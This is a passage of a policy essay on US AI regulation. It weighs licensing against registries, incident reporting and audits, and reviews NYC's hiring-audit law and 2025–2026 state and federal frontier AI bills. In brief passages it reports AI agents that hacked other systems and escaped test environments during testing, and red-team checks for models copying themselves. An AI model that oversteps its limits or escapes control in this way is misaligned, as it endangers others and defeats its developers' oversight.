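Howard's argument is strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also when the argument for licensing is strongest. In that case, his argument depends on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Open weights let many more people look for flaws, as open-source software has done in cybersecurity. They also let an attacker remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't make people install a safer version. Defenders may well benefit more when the threat is an ordinary software bug, but it is harder to see how millions of helpful users would offset the harm done by one person with a new virus.

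Later events also count against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models cause harm only when somebody uses them. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other systems did so during testing. Altman said in October that the industry needs new liability rules for what models do during training.

These critics also argued that licensing was nearly impossible to enforce. Howard pointed out that people could train a model together over the internet on ordinary gaming computers, though he admitted that this would be hard to organise on a large scale. This argument is in some tension with the worry about concentration, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not shut many people out. Both problems could occur if law-abiding start-ups obeyed the rule while criminals and foreign developers ignored it. That bad outcome is a more specific prediction than either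 claim alone, and it depends largely on how expensive the licence is.

Guha and colleagues looked for evidence about cost in other industries. One study of drugs approved between 2009 and 2018 put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another found that new therapeutic devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. But the drug figure covers all research and development, and testing a drug in patients is necessarily slow and expensive. The figure shows that a heavily regulated industry can be very hard to enter, but not how much of the difficulty comes from licensing.

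Occupational licensing provides something closer to a direct test, since only some states license a given trade. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupation, and that unlicensed workers earn less than licensed workers with similar experience and education. Other research has linked lobbying by physicians to a higher chance that a state will license health-care occupations. Licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, together with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, also helped keep Black Americans out of those jobs.

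But studies found that licensing previously unregulated health-care occupations improved the quality of service. Stricter requirements seem to bring smaller gains. This mixed record probably favours a basic licence over a demanding one, particularly where customers can't judge quality and a mistake can kill someone. The comparison with AI is loose, because the main AI proposals would license companies or models rather than workers. Some organisations, however, have called for professional standards or licences for data science and machine learning workers.

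The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers. The DP Tribune reported that soon after the 2023 hearing, Altman said regulators "shouldn't mess with models below the threshold" and called open-source models and small start-ups important. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, a 2026 bill would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and spending on AI, though an early critic noted that the regulator could change those limits.

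Such exemptions address most of the complaint about start-ups. They do much less for open weights, because the developer of an open frontier model may be a very large company. If a licence required the developer to be able to withdraw the model, no open-weight model could qualify. An exemption based on size could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

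### How the companies' positions changed

Narayanan and Kapoor treated the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to serve themselves. If that fully explained the lobbying, the leading companies should have kept asking for licences.

In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before AI models are released, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked instead for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government would be better at finding dangerous models but would have no new power to stop them.

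Anthropic, by contrast, moved toward supporting binding rules. In 2023 it voluntarily promised not to release models that could be misused catastrophically. By June 2026 Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI, and had called for "more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). He told ABC News that the government should be able to block unsafe models "in a narrow way" (Good Morning America, 2026).

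Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas licensing requires the company to show that its model is safe enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei published another appeal for federal rules on 30 November, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

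This history counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, since the leading companies disagree and OpenAI now opposes what it once proposed. But it does not show that the companies are disinterested. Testing without a veto would burden OpenAI less than a licence, and a company can benefit from a rule by writing its details. Marcus had warned the senators about capture while also asking for an agency. He might have had in mind something like Anthropic's draft, although public criticism made the company reconsider.

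The companies also disagree about open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a 2026 letter supporting them, signed by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft (which had proposed licences in 2023) and more than a hundred other companies. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". That condition may soon be very important, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

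### Models from abroad

Chinese companies also publish capable open-weight models, and the US government can't make them apply for a licence. Congress could forbid American companies to host or sell unlicensed Chinese models, but it could do little about copies people had already downloaded. If these models matched the best American ones, strict licensing would mainly push customers and criminals towards models no American agency had reviewed.

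David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump had chosen to advise him on AI, made a related argument in August 2026. He opposed "a DMV for AI", comparing licensing to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said it would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026).

How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Altman said in October that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's. If he is right, an American licence would still control when the most dangerous abilities first appear for as long as the lead lasts, and the government could use that time to prepare. But a review as slow as the FDA's for drugs, which takes ten months, might use up most of the lead. The 30 days that Trump's voluntary testing order allows probably would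 not.

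## Registration, incident reporting and outside audits instead of a licence

Some critics of licensing still wanted the government to know much more about AI than it did in 2023. Guha and colleagues ended their paper with four recommendations, none of which would make a company wait for permission. They did not rule out stricter controls in sensitive areas, but they thought the most pressing problem was how little the government knew. Companies learn about new risks as they build and sell their models, while officials have little ability to discover those risks or check what the companies tell them.

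They therefore recommended adverse event reporting, a system for telling a regulator about harms and malfunctions after they occur. They also wanted third-party audits, with a public body to supervise the auditors. They advised Congress not to create a single AI regulator, because at least eight federal agencies already had some authority over AI, and a new agency might hire away their few experts.

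In their last recommendation, they warned against assuming that principles such as fairness are easy to turn into tests. If Congress passes only general principles, companies and officials will decide how to trade one aim against another. But if it tries to settle the details itself, it may fail to agree and pass nothing, as had happened with privacy for a decade.

### Reporting harm

American regulators already collect reports about drugs, aircraft, workplaces and consumer products. A similar system for AI would need fairly little technical expertise to set up, because nobody would have to agree in advance on a test for dangerous models. Officials could look for patterns in the reports and then decide whether a new rule was worth having.

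*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence that such reports can be useful. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, and reports to the national vaccine database predicted real safety problems. But some people complain more than others. For example, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad street conditions to their city. AI makes this worse, since someone whose job application was rejected by software may not know that software was involved.

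Incident reporting is cheap and probably the easiest of these ideas to justify, but it works best for frequent, small-scale harms. It would do little about the first AI-assisted pandemic unless there were near misses beforehand. Near misses do happen, as when agents got out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, and a legal duty to report them would also cover companies that preferred to keep quiet.

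### A registry of frontier models

One argument for registration is that reports are more useful if officials can tell which model each one is about. In July 2023 Cuéllar, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the largest models, starting just above the size of GPT-4. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield restated the proposal and explained how it would work.

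Under registration, a developer would tell the government how much computation and data it had used to train a model, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to pass any test. The entries would be confidential, and the staff who read them would gradually build the expertise that government lacked.

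Guha and colleagues objected that a size threshold would track risk no better for registration than for licences. Hadfield's reasonable answer is that the threshold marks the limit of what the government knows, not the point where danger begins. She expected officials to move it as they learned more.

Businesses that bought AI would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. This would spread enforcement across the whole market and reach foreign developers who wanted American customers. The government could also make customers stop using a model by suspending its registration.

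That power makes the registry close to a licence that every developer gets automatically and can later lose. The main difference from Altman's proposal is that the model is already on sale while officials are reading about it, so they may use the power too late. Criminals who download an open-weight model certainly wouldn't check the registry, and Hadfield left open whether a business that downloads one for its own use would have to.

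The federal government briefly had part of such a system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. These tests covered, for example, whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or could copy itself. But Hadfield points out that the order did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Hadfield, the United States still had no registry specifically for AI in 2026, though China had registries for algorithms and chatbots.

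The value of a registry also depends on the quality of its entries. Organisations that run clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, but Guha and colleagues cite a study that found violations of the reporting rules in almost 55 percent of the trials it sampled. Officials could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day for late reports but had avoided doing so. Registration worked better for hedge funds, which misreported less when they had to register.

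The clinical-trial result is a serious warning, but a registry for frontier models would be much easier to police as long as its threshold stayed high enough to exclude most models. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, already hosted more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues were writing.

Guha and colleagues propose that developers register their safety tests in advance, as researchers do with clinical trials, including the data and measurements they will use. This would make the entries more trustworthy, because a developer could no longer run ten tests and report only the three that went well.

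### What makes an audit trustworthy

Without an audit, officials often can't tell whether a registry entry is true. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff check its system. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a city tests software before buying it. Third-party auditors are supposed to be independent of both, but Raji and colleagues warned that the label can mean very little. If the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and can ignore the findings, the audit may be no better than one by its own staff.

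HireVue hired a consulting firm to audit its hiring software and advertised the result as a successful civil rights audit. But HireVue had limited what the firm examined, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software, advertised a neutral audit but had helped decide which questions its auditors would ask.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

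- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent. Some audits cost less than taking all the measurements would have, which suggests the auditors skipped some.

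The new system made false passes 80 percent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

Guha and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that auditors are more truthful when the government pays them. That slightly overstates the result, because the four changes were made together and Duflo and colleagues say that the experiment cannot separate their effects. The surprise measurements may have mattered as much as the source of the money. The trial is also a reason not to rely on formal safeguards, because Gujarat already certified its auditors and stopped them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

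Copying this for AI would be difficult. Particulates have a legal limit and a second engineer can measure them again, but nobody has an equivalent limit for how much a model may help someone make a weapon. Even experienced inspectors disagree when a standard leaves room for judgement. In one study of health inspections, inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review made them more consistent. Standards bodies could write clearer rules for AI, but they are slow. American researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard came out in 1986.

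Guha and colleagues suggest modelling supervision on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. Congress created the board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client.

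In 2022 the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected. Critics say this shows that the board is too gentle with the accounting firms. The figure shows that audits can go wrong very often even in an old profession with detailed standards. But research has found that the board's inspections improve audits, and without them many of the deficiencies would go unnoticed. AI auditing is much younger and would probably need at least as much checking.

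Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further by creating a market in private regulators. The government would set an outcome, such as not making it any easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon. Private firms would compete to design tests and rules that achieve it, and each AI company would choose one of these firms as its regulator. The government would license the firms but not the AI models.

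Licensing private regulators would bring in expertise that the government can't hire, but it would also let companies choose who checks them, which is what went wrong in Gujarat. Raji and colleagues describe the same problem with car inspections, where owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. The proposal therefore depends on whether the government would notice a lax private regulator and take away its licence, which would require the government to have some of that expertise itself.

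### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried compulsory AI audits. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it is using the tools. Pymetrics and a political consulting firm had lobbied together for the law.

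The city planned to start enforcement in January 2023 but delayed it twice, after many comments and questions about what an audit had to include. It published final rules in April and began enforcing them in July. Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules still left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

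About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The study can't show how many of the roughly 95 percent of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave the software's scores more weight than anything else would need an audit. An employer with nothing on its website might have been breaking the law, or might not have used such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it prevents outsiders from measuring how many employers disobey.

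Employers also had good reason not to publish bad results. The city's law sets no pass mark, so a tool with bad results is still legal under it, but publishing them could help someone sue the employer under federal discrimination law. A lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. This may be why nearly all the published results met the federal 80 percent rule of thumb for selection rates.

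*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits its authors could find from the law's first sixteen months and found that missing data could hide a serious problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 80 percent of the men's, which just meets the rule of thumb. Now suppose the tool also rejected another 50 women who hadn't stated their sex. The published audit could leave them out, even though counting them would lower the women's rate to 40 out of 150, or about 53 percent of the men's. The city also kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool was improving.

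DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's review of how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75 percent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

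New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to audit achieves little if companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks the results. It is weaker evidence against auditing frontier models. A frontier-model law could cover a handful of well-known companies and use a compute threshold that is hard to dispute, so null compliance would be much less of a problem. The choice of auditor and the lack of a pass mark would still be problems.

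### State laws and federal drafts

By 2026, lawmakers had followed the 2023 recommendation for incident reporting more closely than any other. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents.

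New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect in January 2027.

These laws cover much less than Guha and colleagues had in mind. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model, but it would not cover a biased hiring tool. California also doesn't require outside audits, though the larger companies must say how they use outside evaluators.

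In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their own safety frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These would explain how a company protects its model weights, responds to safety incidents and manages the risks of using a model internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

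The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) into federal standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. State attorneys general could still enforce them. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a maximum. That is a drawback if the federal rules turn out to be too weak, because states could not strengthen theirs until the three years were up.

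The draft was still open for comment in June, and Congress had not passed it by early December. By then Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues say would not override stronger state laws. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which goes well beyond what Guha and colleagues recommended.

A Senate bill from September is closer to what Guha and colleagues advised. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that two Democrats and two Republicans wanted the Federal Trade Commission, an existing agency, to enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. Guha and colleagues had doubted that the commission could run a large auditing programme, but checking disclosures is a smaller job.

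Both SB 53 and the Great American AI Act draft let each large developer set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. This is consistent with the warning that principles are hard to turn into tests, since neither relies on an agreed test. But it also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, and one that chose a lax threshold could publish it, follow it and still comply with the law.
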